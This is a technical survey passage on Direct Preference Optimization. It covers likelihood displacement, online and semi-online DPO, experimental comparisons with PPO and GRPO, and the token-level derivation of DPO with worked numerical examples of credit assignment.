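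Displacement can reverse the intended effect of training. Razin and colleagues generated pairs of responses to unsafe prompts and used DPO to train models to refuse. The models were already fairly safe, so for more than 70% of the prompts both responses were refusals. Refusal rates on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores raised refusal rates instead. Adding a supervised loss on the preferred responses also raised them, but by less.

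The experiment is a hard case because both responses in most pairs were refusals. Razin and colleagues note that DPO often works well for general instruction following, where displacement may usually be harmless.

Later work looks beyond individual gradient steps. Gopalan and colleagues give a one-parameter example in which the best response loses probability at the exact minimum of the loss, while a worse response gains. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2026), a follow-up by Razin and other colleagues, studies learning dynamics. Shi and colleagues cite it as further evidence that DPO is not an ideal way to estimate rewards.

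### Fresh comparisons from the current policy

Online DPO uses the same loss but draws new pairs from the current policy during training and obtains labels for them. This addresses the coverage problem. In the counterexample, the policy returned the uncovered response C with probability 0.095, so about 17% of new pairs would compare C with A or B. If C is bad, training on those labels brings its probability back down.

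The bound on the shortfall includes errors on responses from the optimal policy and from the learned policy, so a fixed dataset has to cover both. Fresh labelled pairs drawn from the current policy cover the learned policy automatically, but the current policy must still produce the optimal policy's responses often enough for them to be labelled. HyPO's samples limit the distance from the reference policy, but because they are unlabelled, they cannot correct the implicit reward as fresh labelled pairs can.

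Fresh pairs can also bring the DPO gradient close to that of the KL-regularised objective. For two responses $y$ and $y'$, let $\Delta r^*$ be the true reward gap and $\Delta\hat r$ the implicit one. Both gradients are averages of

$$\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)\big)\times\text{error}$$

The objective uses the error $\Delta r^*-\Delta\hat r$, with both responses drawn from the current policy. DPO uses $\sigma(\Delta r^*)-\sigma(\Delta\hat r)$, which is approximately $\sigma'(\Delta\hat r)$ times the first error when the two gaps are close. The PILAF sampler cancels the factor $\sigma'(\Delta\hat r)$ by drawing pairs with probability proportional to $\pi_\theta(y)\,\pi_\theta(y')/\sigma'(\Delta\hat r)$. Compared with ordinary sampling from the policy, this increases the frequency of pairs with an implicit gap of 2, relative to pairs with no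 gap, by a factor of about 2.4.

Shi and colleagues prove that online DPO with this sampler approximately follows the gradient of the true objective, up to a scale factor for each prompt. The approximation gets worse when rewards are large or the implicit reward fits them badly.

With a weak policy class, fresh comparisons help in some cases but not in others. In the earlier class, the third response's implicit reward is the average of the other two. Shi and colleagues also limit the implicit reward gap between the first two responses to at most 4 in either direction. If $\beta=1$ and the true rewards are 24, 12 and 0, offline DPO on evenly distributed pairs stops at a gap of about 1.5, because comparisons of the second response with the third pull the gap down. As an online policy comes to favour the first response, it rarely draws that pair, so the gap grows to its limit of 4 and the objective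 rises from 15.6 to 20.3. Two-stage RLHF with an equally restricted reward model would do no better than the offline policy.

However, if the rewards are 12, 12 and 0, online DPO stays at the uniform policy even with PILAF. The two good responses have equal rewards, so comparisons between them keep returning the gap between them to zero. The uniform policy achieves an objective value of 8.0, while RLHF with the true reward reaches 9.9 by favouring one of the good responses.

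## DPO and reinforcement learning compared in experiments

Experiments can show whether DPO or two-stage RLHF does better on particular models and data, but the results are hard to interpret. The methods differ in reward model, source of responses and training loss, and any of these differences can affect the result, as can the choice of data and the effort spent on tuning.

### The original results

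Rafailov and colleagues began with a task in which they could compute the true reward. GPT-2-large had to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier supplied both the preference labels and the final scores. They made 22 training runs, varying the method and how close the policy had to stay to the reference policy. They measured the average reward and the KL divergence every 100 steps.

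DPO earned more reward than PPO at every plotted divergence from the reference policy, even when PPO was trained on the classifier's scores, which were the true reward, instead of a learned reward. No policy can earn more at a given divergence than the one that is optimal for the true reward, so PPO's shortfall when trained on these scores came from poor optimisation, not from an inaccurate reward model.

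The second task was to summarise Reddit posts with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, and PPO's did so 57% of the time. Both figures are for a sampling temperature of 0, at which the model always picks the most probable token. At high temperatures, PPO's win rate could fall to that of the original GPT-J, while DPO's fell much less. On news articles, which neither model had been trained on, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO won 26%.

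People who compared the two methods' summaries directly preferred DPO's 58% of the time. In the same comparison, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries 54% of the time when the prompt also asked for conciseness, but only 47% when it asked simply for the better summary. Rafailov and colleagues used the first prompt for their main results because GPT-4's judgments then agreed better with people's. DPO's lead under that prompt, four points above an even split, is smaller than the seven-point difference between the prompts.

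The dialogue experiments had no working PPO model to compare with DPO. A publicly available one failed, with every prompt and temperature tried, to beat a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters that had not been fine-tuned. Best-of-128 sampling, which draws 128 responses and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest, served as the substitute, and DPO did as well or better. Overall, the DPO paper's experiments showed that DPO works on models of up to 6 billion parameters, but they left open how a well-tuned PPO would compare.

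### Tuning and data

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, showed how much PPO depends on its settings. They trained a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model on APPS, a collection of programming problems with test cases. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 38.6% of the introductory problems within five attempts. PPO with a batch size of 64 reduced this to 18.0%. The figure returned to 38.1% when they normalised PPO's advantage estimates, which measure how much better than expected each response was. Larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and letting the reference policy slowly follow the trained policy raised it to 44.4%.

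With these improvements, PPO also did better than DPO on dialogue. GPT-4 preferred the PPO version of Llama 2 7B in 42% of comparisons and the DPO version in 30%, and the rest were ties. PPO had a smaller lead, 36% to 28%, over an iterative form of DPO that trained on the model's own responses, labelled by a learned reward model.

Their safety experiments help to separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the data. In the preference labels, the preferred response is the more helpful one if both are safe, and the safer one otherwise. Helpfulness in the table is an evaluation model's score relative to Beaver, a published model.

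| Training of Llama 2 7B | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, starting from a general instruction-following model | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO, after fine-tuning on safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs in which both responses are unsafe | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| Also without pairs in which both are safe | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, fourth round | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO, starting from the general model | 99.5% | 1.69 |
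| PPO, after fine-tuning on safe responses | 99.6% | 4.47 |

A better starting model and cleaner pairs raised DPO's safety rate by 40 points without any change to the algorithm. The last filter removed pairs of safe responses, which were the only pairs labelled for helpfulness, so DPO had no training signal for it. The DPO model in the main comparison with PPO has exactly the same scores as this filtered version, so part of its disadvantage in helpfulness came from the choice of data. Even so, PPO was more helpful than every DPO version trained from the same fine-tuned model, and it was almost always safe.

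The largest differences were on code. On CodeContests, a harder set of competition problems, the supervised model solved 15.2% of the test problems when it could submit ten of 1,000 generated programs. PPO raised this to 22.4%. DPO, trained on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, solved none and often produced meaningless code. This result is weak evidence about learned reward models, because PPO's reward came from running the test cases. PPO also received feedback on its own programs throughout training, while DPO learned from programs written by others.

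Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, compared the methods across a wider range of tasks. They started from Tülu 2 13B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, and used the same preference pairs for DPO and for PPO's reward model. PPO had the higher average score on 11 benchmarks with each of the five datasets, by 0.1 to 1.2 points and by 0.7 points on average. The choice of data mattered far more, with DPO's average ranging from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets.

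PPO's largest lead over DPO was 2.9 points, in coding, but it trailed DPO by 2.5 points in truthfulness. PPO also led by 2.3 points in safety, but that lead depends on one dataset. Volunteers on Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing models, often preferred unsafe responses, and training on their choices gave safety scores of 67.3 with DPO and 79.4 with PPO. On the other four datasets, DPO led in safety by an average of 0.2 points.

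Ivison and colleagues also varied the reward model while keeping PPO. Increasing the reward model's size from 13 to 70 billion parameters raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 53% to 58%, but the average over all benchmarks rose only from 62.2 to 62.8. Training the 13-billion-parameter reward model on a broader mixture of data raised its score on RewardBench, which tests how well reward models rank responses, from 61.0 to 79.8. The policy trained with it was slightly worse overall, at 61.6, so a reward model that ranks responses more accurately on a benchmark does not necessarily produce a better policy.

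These studies are consistent with evidence cited in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) that DPO is more sensitive than PPO to data quality and to a mismatch between the preference data and the base model.

### Why a separate reward model might help

A reward model fitted to a set of comparisons cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons do. It is therefore puzzling that training a policy through one should help. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, first prove that, as in Shi and colleagues' analysis, it makes no difference if optimisation is exact and both networks can express the same rewards. (With a reference policy, the proof also requires the policy class to contain the ideal solutions.)

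They then tested this on Reddit summaries with Pythia models of 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. To rule out differences between PPO and DPO, they used the DPO loss for both routes. Offline DPO trained directly on the human comparisons. The other route had four steps:

1. Train a separate reward model on the same comparisons, starting from the same supervised model.
2. Sample 25 summaries of each post from the policy.
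3. Rank them with the reward model, and pair the best with the worst.
4. Train the policy on these pairs with the DPO loss.

Swamy and colleagues call this online DPO, although they sample the summaries in one batch before training instead of sampling new ones as the policy changes. Its win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, was about 10 to 12 points higher than that of offline DPO when both started from the same supervised model and took the same number of gradient steps. It also improved policies already trained with offline DPO, without new human labels.

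Several explanations did not account for the whole gap. A missing KL penalty could not be the only cause, because both routes used the same kind of regularisation. Nearly tripling the training set by adding prompts barely changed the win rate, though it should have helped if extra samples simply made optimisation easier.

Another possibility was that reward models make better use of varied data, since many different policies had written the summaries in the human dataset. Swamy and colleagues therefore built a narrower dataset, with pairs sampled from the supervised policy and labelled by GPT-4o. A round of online DPO still improved the offline DPO policy. But when online DPO started from the supervised model, with a reward model relabelling that model's samples, it only roughly matched offline DPO. This suggests that a good part of the original gap came from which policies had written the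 compared summaries.

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that a good reward function is often simpler than its optimal policy. Suppose a summary should mention both people in a story and stay under 20 words. A reward model can check this once the summary is finished, but the policy has to choose each word so that the second person will still fit. If simpler functions take fewer examples to learn, there may be enough comparisons to learn the reward but not to learn the policy directly. Two-stage training then considers only policies that are optimal for simple rewards, while DPO searches among all policies. Shi and colleagues' two-token task, which has a sparse reward, is a theoretical example of the same idea.

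Reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries nearly as well as reward models the same size as the policy. This supports the claim that summaries are fairly simple to judge. Swamy and colleagues also predicted that the gap would disappear on tasks where judging is no simpler than writing, and tested this in two ways.

In one test, the models wrote two-word summaries. Generating so few tokens requires little planning, and Swamy and colleagues compare the task to a contextual bandit. A round of online DPO improved on offline DPO by only about 1 point. In the other test, the reward was ROUGE-L, a metric that measures how much of a human-written reference summary appears in the model's summary in the same order. To judge a summary by this metric, a reward model must in effect learn the reference, and a policy that had learned the reference could copy it. Online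 DPO brought no improvement in this test.

The ROUGE-L test is weaker evidence than it looks, because its offline dataset already consisted of the best and worst of 25 samples from the supervised policy, ranked by the true metric. Offline DPO therefore started with the kind of pairs that online DPO normally adds, and with more accurate labels. That alone might have closed the gap. This objection doesn't apply to the two-word test, where GPT-4o wrote the offline pairs, but two-word summaries may leave less room for improvement.

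The explanation also implies that the gap should disappear with enough human comparisons. In the experiments, it stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points as the amount of data varied. Swamy and colleagues reply that the available data may be far too small for the gap to start closing. That is possible, but then the experiment did not test this prediction.

### How well the implicit reward ranks responses

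DPO's implicit reward can be compared directly with a separate reward model by using both to rank responses. Swamy and colleagues compared three kinds of reward trained from the same supervised models on the same human comparisons:

- a separate reward model;
- the policy's log-probability for the summary, trained without a reference policy;
- DPO's implicit reward.

On held-out comparisons, the separate reward model predicted people's choices best and DPO's implicit reward worst. The order was the same when each reward was used to pick the best of several new summaries, and it became clearer with more candidates. The candidates came from the supervised policy or from a DPO policy, so they differed from the summaries in the human dataset. Swamy and colleagues also cite Lin and colleagues (2024), who found that the implicit reward generalises less well to unfamiliar data than a standard reward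 model.

Part of the difference may come from training settings. The separate reward models used ten times the learning rate and half the batch size of the DPO models. Swamy and colleagues chose the lower rate for DPO because it produced better policies, but it may have made the implicit reward fit the comparisons less closely. Developers using DPO face the same compromise because one set of parameters has to serve as both policy and reward.

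In Shirali and colleagues' experiment with simulated annotators, separate reward models also ranked responses better than DPO did. But DPO's implicit reward can still be useful. In Swamy and colleagues' experiments, using a DPO model's implicit reward to choose among its own summaries improved its win rate.

### Fresh responses with the same source of reward

When Swamy and colleagues moved from offline to online DPO, they changed both who wrote the responses and who labelled them. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) kept the source of the labels fixed. All its runs started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For mathematics, a program checked each answer. For general instructions, a separate reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored each response. Offline DPO used these labels too, so the experiment measures the benefit of fresh responses,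 not any loss from removing the reward model.

The DPO experiments differed in how often the model that generates responses received the policy's latest parameters. Offline DPO never updated this model after the start of training, online DPO updated it at every training step, and semi-online DPO updated it every 5, 10 or 100 steps.

The experiments also included group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method related to PPO. GRPO samples several responses to a prompt and subtracts their average reward from each one's reward. Training then makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. The group average replaces PPO's value model.

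| Method | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

The first two columns show the percentage of mathematics problems solved, and the last two show scores for following instructions, with GPT-4o as judge. Lanchantin and colleagues trained separate models for the two kinds of task.

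Fresh responses made a large difference, especially for instruction following, while the choice between online DPO and GRPO made a small one. GRPO scored higher on Arena-Hard and online DPO scored higher on AlpacaEval 2. In mathematics, updating the generator only every 100 steps gave 58.9% on Math500, as good as updating it at every step, so the responses did not have to be completely fresh. For instruction following, the same interval made training unstable, perhaps because the dataset was so small that 32 steps covered it once.

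The training prompts and the source of the reward had a much larger effect than the algorithm. Online DPO on chat prompts, with rewards from the reward model, lowered accuracy on Math500 from 47.4% to 35.0%, whereas training on mathematics with rewards from the checker raised it to 58.7%. Training on both kinds of task gave 57.3% on Math500 and a score of 65.6 on AlpacaEval 2.

DPO succeeded on mathematics in the experiments of Lanchantin and colleagues but failed on code in those of Xu and colleagues, although both used automatic checks. One likely reason is that the preference pairs came from different sources. Lanchantin and colleagues took both responses from a recent version of the policy and skipped a prompt if all its answers were right or all were wrong. In the APPS experiments, Xu and colleagues sampled five programs from the base model for each problem, and used a solution from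 the dataset as the winner if none was correct. Iterative DPO on these pairs lowered the 34-billion-parameter model's success rate on introductory problems from 38.6% to 34.2%. The tasks and models also differed, so the cause remains uncertain.

Fresh pairs may also reduce the drop in the probability of preferred responses that often occurs in offline DPO. In the mathematics runs, the log-probabilities of preferred responses did not fall substantially, and adding a supervised loss to keep them from falling did not help.

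Online DPO is less simple than the original method because it has to generate responses during training. Lanchantin and colleagues also often saw runs diverge suddenly. This became less common when they increased a small constant in the optimiser that prevents large updates when gradients are near zero. In some runs on mathematics, keeping the reference policy fixed also made responses collapse to very short lengths, and reward fell.

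*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) found little difference between DPO and PPO on smaller models. It reports average scores over eight categories, including mathematics, coding and writing. PPO led by 0.24 points on SmolLM-3B (4.94 to 4.70), and DPO led by 0.22 on Llama-3.2-3B (6.45 to 6.23). On a third model, DPO scored 7.39 and PPO 7.37. But neither method moved any model's average by more than 0.14 points from its starting value, so these results cannot show which algorithm is better.

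### DPO in practice

DPO spread quickly after 2023 because it was simple to run offline. Mistral AI was among the early adopters. By 2025, Lanchantin and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, described DPO and GRPO as the standard methods for aligning language models. They associate DPO mainly with open-ended tasks and GRPO with models trained to reason before answering. Swamy and colleagues observe that developers of the most capable models almost always train a separate reward model and then use online reinforcement learning.

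Online DPO overlaps with reinforcement learning because a reward model or an answer checker labels its pairs. A developer who adopts it therefore still needs a source of rewards, and the DPO loss replaces only the reinforcement-learning update. Semi-online training lets the developer generate many responses in parallel between updates of the generator. Lanchantin and colleagues expect this to be useful for agents, whose long runs would otherwise hold up training.

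## DPO over a sequence of tokens

In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues rederive the DPO loss, treating each token, rather than the whole response, as an action. The log-ratio of a single token can then be interpreted on its own, so a DPO model could in principle be used to identify which parts of a response made it good or bad.

### The token-level MDP

A Markov decision process (MDP) has states, actions, rewards and a rule that gives the next state. In the token-level MDP:

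- the state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, $(x,y_{<t})$, so $s_1$ is the prompt alone;
- the action is the next token, $y_t$;
- the next state is the same text with the new token appended, so chance plays no part in the transition;
- each token earns a reward $r(s_t,y_t)$, and the end marker ends the episode.

The reward of a response is the sum of its tokens' rewards, and the Bradley–Terry model compares two such sums.

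PPO operates in this MDP, although the reward model in two-stage RLHF scores only complete responses. The last token receives the score, and every earlier token receives only its share of the KL penalty. Giving the score at the end does not change the optimal policy, because the total reward is the same wherever in the response the score is given. But it makes learning harder, because a score at token 300 gives little information about the effect of token 12. This is why PPO needs its value model.

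### The derivation

At the last token, the choice is an ordinary bandit problem. At an earlier token, the worth of an action also includes what the rest of the response can achieve:

$$Q^*(s_t,y_t)=r(s_t,y_t)+V^*(s_{t+1})$$

Here $V^*(s)$ is the highest value of the KL-regularised objective attainable from state $s$ onwards. It is zero once the response is complete. With $Q^*$ in place of the reward, the closed form for the bandit applies to each token:

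$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{(Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s))/\beta},\qquad V^*(s)=\beta\log\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta}$$

Together these are the soft Bellman equations, "soft" because $V^*$ is a smoothed maximum over the possible tokens. (Rafailov and colleagues add $\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to $Q^*$. In that convention, $Q^*$ is $\beta$ times the scores that the network outputs before the softmax, up to a constant for each state.)

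Taking logarithms shows that $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for one token equals $Q^*-V^*$, the optimal advantage. Substituting the definition of $Q^*$ and solving for the reward gives

$$r(s_t,y_t)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}+V^*(s_t)-V^*(s_{t+1})$$

When we add this up over the response, every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The sum telescopes, and only the values of the prompt and of the complete response remain. The latter is zero, so

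$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(s_t,y_t)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+V^*(x)$$

The value of the prompt, $V^*(x)$, equals $\beta\log Z(x)$. It cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt, as in the bandit derivation, so the DPO loss is unchanged.

Rafailov and colleagues also prove that each token-level reward function corresponds to exactly one $Q^*$. Each new token lengthens the text, so no state repeats, and one can compute $Q^*$ backwards from the ends of the responses.

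### A two-token example

Suppose the prompt asks why the sky is blue, and the responses A, B and C of the running example are "Just because", "Light reflects" and "Light scatters". Each word is one token, and the second word ends the response. The reference policy starts with "Just" or "Light", each with probability 0.5. After "Just" it always writes "because". After "Light" it writes "reflects" with probability 0.6 and "scatters" with probability 0.4. The three responses then have their usual probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their rewards of 0, 1 and 2 are given after the second word, and $\beta=1$.

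Working backwards, we find that the value after "Just" is 0 and the value after "Light" is $\log(0.6e+0.4e^2)\approx 1.523$. The value of the prompt is then $\log(0.5+0.5e^{1.523})\approx 1.027$, which matches the earlier $\beta\log Z(x)$. The optimal policy starts with "Light" with probability 0.821 and then writes "scatters" with probability 0.644, so the probability of C is their product, 0.529, as found before.

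| Response | Log-ratio of first word | Log-ratio of second word | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Just because | −1.027 | 0 | −1.027 |
| B: Light reflects | 0.496 | −0.523 | −0.027 |
| C: Light scatters | 0.496 | 0.477 | 0.973 |

The sums are the implicit rewards of the three responses. The individual log-ratios differ from the words' rewards. "Light" has a reward of 0 but a positive log-ratio, because it leads to better responses than "Just" does. "Reflects" has a reward of 1 but a negative log-ratio, because "scatters" would have given a reward of 2.

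### What the cancellation requires

The derivation relies on the chosen token determining the next state, so that $Q^*$ contains the value of that state alone. If chance also affected the next state, as when an agent calls a search engine, $Q^*$ would contain an average over the values of possible next states, and the values would not generally telescope.

Both responses must also start from the same text. Otherwise two different prompt values remain, as in the earlier comparison across prompts.

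Finally, both responses must be complete. Suppose someone compares only the first words "Light" and "Just". Their log-ratios differ by 1.523, so the formula predicts that "Light" wins 82% of the time, although neither word has received any reward. The difference comes from the values of the two unfinished texts. *From r to Q* therefore assumes that every labelled response runs to its end marker. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) also notes that the Bradley–Terry model for whole responses does not model preferences between partial ones.

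Averaging the token rewards instead of summing them also breaks the cancellation. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*, define the reward of a response as the average reward of its tokens, so that long responses have no advantage. If the preferred response has $N$ tokens and the other has $M$, the difference between their rewards contains $V^*(x)(1/N-1/M)$, which vanishes only if the lengths are equal. They approximate this term and some others by a single constant for all pairs.

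### Potential-based shaping

Many different token-level rewards lead to the same preferences. Rafailov and colleagues call two of them equivalent if some function $\Phi$ of the state, known as a potential, satisfies

$$r'(s_t,y_t)=r(s_t,y_t)+\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$$

They credit Ng, Harada and Russell with proving in 1999 that this change, called potential-based shaping, leaves the optimal policy the same. The potentials telescope over a complete response, as the values do. If $\Phi$ is zero for complete responses, the total reward changes only by $-\Phi(x)$, which is the shift between equivalent rewards in the bandit.

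In the example, a potential of 1 after "Light" and 0 everywhere else moves one point of reward from the second word to the first. Using $V^*$ as the potential gives the log-ratios.

| Word | Reward at the end | One point moved to "Light" | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just | 0 | 0 | −1.027 |
| because | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Light | 0 | 1 | 0.496 |
| reflects | 1 | 0 | −0.523 |
| scatters | 2 | 1 | 0.477 |

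All three columns predict the same preferences between complete responses, so labels on whole responses are not enough to determine whether "Light" was worth a point in itself or only for what could follow it.

In theory, the log-ratios themselves are less ambiguous. Only one policy is optimal, so the preference probabilities for every pair of responses would determine the log-ratio of every token, but real datasets contain far fewer comparisons. Suppose annotators compare only C and A, and choose C 88.1% of the time. One policy that fits these labels perfectly starts with "Light" 88.1% of the time and leaves the probability of "scatters" at 0.4, so "scatters" has a log-ratio of 0. Another starts with "Light" 76.7% of the time and then writes "scatters" with probability 0.9, which gives "scatters" a log-ratio of 0.811. Which policy training produces depends on how the network generalises.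 For this reason, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) call the credit that such training gives to individual tokens "weakly identified" in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*.

### Beam search with a DPO model

Some methods improve a response by searching over possible continuations, scoring each partial response with a reward model and a value function. Telescoping suggests a shortcut. After $K$ tokens,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{K}\big[r(s_t,y_t)+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)\big]+V^*(s_{K+1})=V^*(x)+\beta\sum_{t=1}^{K}\log\pi^*(y_t\mid s_t)$$

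Searching for the partial response with the highest score on the left is thus the same as searching for the most probable one under the optimal policy. The paper prints $V^*(x)$ with a minus sign, but this does not affect the search because the prompt is fixed. The score includes $\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so the search does not maximise reward alone. In the example at $\beta=10$, a perfect search would return A, the most probable response, even though it is the worst.

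Beam search approximates this search. It keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial responses, called beams, extends each by one token, and again keeps the most probable results. Rafailov and colleagues tried it on Pythia 2.8B models trained with DPO to summarise Reddit posts, at three values of $\beta$. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with those that annotators had preferred. Five beams raised the win rate by 10 to 15 points over a single beam. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, despite GPT-4's known preference for length. One summary generated with 20 beams continued into a word-for-word copy of the post.

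They interpret the decline as over-optimisation of the learned reward. A GPT-J model trained with PPO showed a similar pattern, but its win rate already fell with more than two beams. The gain at five beams is probably real, since a win rate measured on 256 posts has a standard error of about 3 points. The gain is weaker evidence for the theory, because beam search also avoids the improbable tokens that random sampling sometimes draws. Running beam search on the supervised model would have helped separate the two effects, but they don't report doing so.

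### Does DPO credit the right tokens?

Rafailov and colleagues' evidence on credit assignment is qualitative. In one example, they took a correct summary of a Reddit post by a job applicant who had named a salary range of 38,000 to 45,000 dollars and was offered 38,000. They changed the offer in the summary to "250k" and the entry-level job to a "management position". The log-ratios of a DPO-trained model stood out at both errors and stayed at similar levels for the other words, although its training labels covered only whole summaries. Rafailov and colleagues give a few more examples and call for a larger study. The examples show that a DPO-trained model can detect conspicuous errors, but not how often it does.

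Other researchers have published contrary examples. On a school mathematics problem, Chen and colleagues found that DPO gave large rewards to line breaks and did not single out important figures, including the incorrect "$135". In an example in *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025), DPO's rewards were nearly uniform across tokens, though several wrong tokens received lower ones. Both works use their example to promote a competing method.

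An important correct token can rightly receive a low reward. A probability cannot exceed 1, so if the reference policy gives a token a probability of 0.99, its log-ratio is at most $\log(1/0.99)\approx 0.01$. The word "because" in the two-token example has a log-ratio of exactly zero for this reason. The optimal advantage measures how much a choice improved the prospects, and there is little choice when the preceding text almost determines the next number. The reward should still penalise a wrong number, unless an earlier token had already caused the error.

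Which tokens receive the most credit also depends on when in training one measures it. Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, ranked tokens by the size of their log-ratios during DPO training and found that the top tokens early and late in training overlapped by only 56%. They suggest that odd credits, such as those for line breaks, reflect an early stage of training, because the ranking gradually approaches that of the final checkpoint. But the ranking must match the final one by the end of the run, so this doesn't show that the final credits are correct.

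In a larger test, Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained several kinds of reward model on the same preference data and measured how often they picked the preferred response from only the first half of each. Implicit rewards trained with a DPO-style loss were right 74% to 80% of the time, compared with 48% to 60% for ordinary reward models, which are not trained to score unfinished text. On complete responses, the implicit rewards were less accurate than the ordinary reward models, at 78% to 84% compared with 84% to 94%.

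Partial sums of log-ratios thus carry information about the outcome, as the theory predicts. This information need not come from the decisive tokens, because tone and formatting are also visible in the first half. Some reliance on such features is plausible, since Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) conclude from theory and experiments in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that implicit reward models depend more on superficial token-level cues than reward models with a separate output layer do.

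### Weighting tokens in the DPO loss

Several methods give some tokens more weight than others in the loss. *Not All Preferences are What You Need for Post-Training* (2025) describes SePO, which uses another model to score tokens, then trains only on high-scoring tokens from preferred responses and low-scoring tokens from rejected ones. *TGDPO* (2025) uses existing token-level rewards in the DPO loss. Se-DPO uses a small network to weight each token by the size of its current log-ratio and how uncertain the reference policy was at that point, so it needs no outside scores.

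Zhao and colleagues justify the weights by letting $\beta$ vary between tokens, which they say stops the partition functions from cancelling. However, their derivation treats each token as a separate bandit and leaves out later rewards. With the full Bellman equation, the values still telescope as long as $\beta$ depends only on the text before the token. If $\beta$ is 1 for the first word of the example and 2 for the second, the weighted sums for B and C are 0.023 and 1.023, which still differ by 1.

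Se-DPO loses the cancellation because its weights depend on the chosen token and on the rest of the response. Its training loss also doesn't match the formula meant to justify it. The formula multiplies the log-ratio of token $t$ by the token's penalty weight $\beta_t$, whereas the loss multiplies it by $\beta^2/\beta_t$. The weights are therefore better understood as a heuristic.

Compared with DPO, the heuristic raised the win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 40.8% to 50.6% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 36.2% to 43.3% on Arena-Hard, with one of two sources of labels. But it lowered the score on MT-Bench, a third test of instruction following, from 8.2 to 6.9.

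### Labelling partial responses

Gao and colleagues address the weak identification more directly, by training on partial responses. Their reward model, IPVRM, learns from mathematics problems with checkable answers. It scores the first $t$ tokens of a solution by their average log-ratio:

$$\bar v(t)=\frac{\beta}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_i\mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid s_i)}$$

If the final answer is correct, the loss at every position is $-\log\sigma(\bar v(t)-m)$, which pushes the score up. If it is wrong, the loss is $-\log\sigma(-\bar v(t)-m)$, which pushes the score down. The constant $m$ widens the gap between the scores in the two cases.

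A sound first step in a failed solution therefore gets a bad label, but such labels can average out across solutions that share the step. If seven of ten solutions with the same opening succeed, then with $m=0$ the loss for that opening is lowest at $\sigma(\bar v)=0.7$, the observed success rate. The actual scores are not calibrated probabilities, because the margin is positive and the training pairs are selected.

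Gao and colleagues compared IPVRM with a DPO-trained implicit reward on two tasks. The first was choosing the best of several complete solutions, scored by the accuracy of the chosen answers. The second was ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can locate mistakes in the steps of a solution and is scored by F1 on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Base model | Best solution: DPO | Best solution: IPVRM | Locating mistakes: DPO | Locating mistakes: IPVRM |
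|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 26.3 | 28.1 | 27.8 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.7 | 46.8 | 42.4 | 45.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7.7 | 8.6 | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 19.9 | 20.7 | 31.9 | 38.3 |

DPO is close to IPVRM at choosing complete solutions but clearly worse at locating mistakes, especially with small models. Part of the gap in locating mistakes may come from formatting, because the training solutions had explicitly marked reasoning steps and the ProcessBench solutions did not. The test therefore measures robustness to a new format as well as credit assignment.

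Labels on final answers may limit performance. On the same benchmark, Nikulkov reports 43.2 for the implicit reward of an 8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO, and 44.9 for his own method, which trains a reward model's intermediate scores to predict its final score. A 72-billion-parameter model trained on labels for individual steps scored 78.3, but it was also larger, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the labels.

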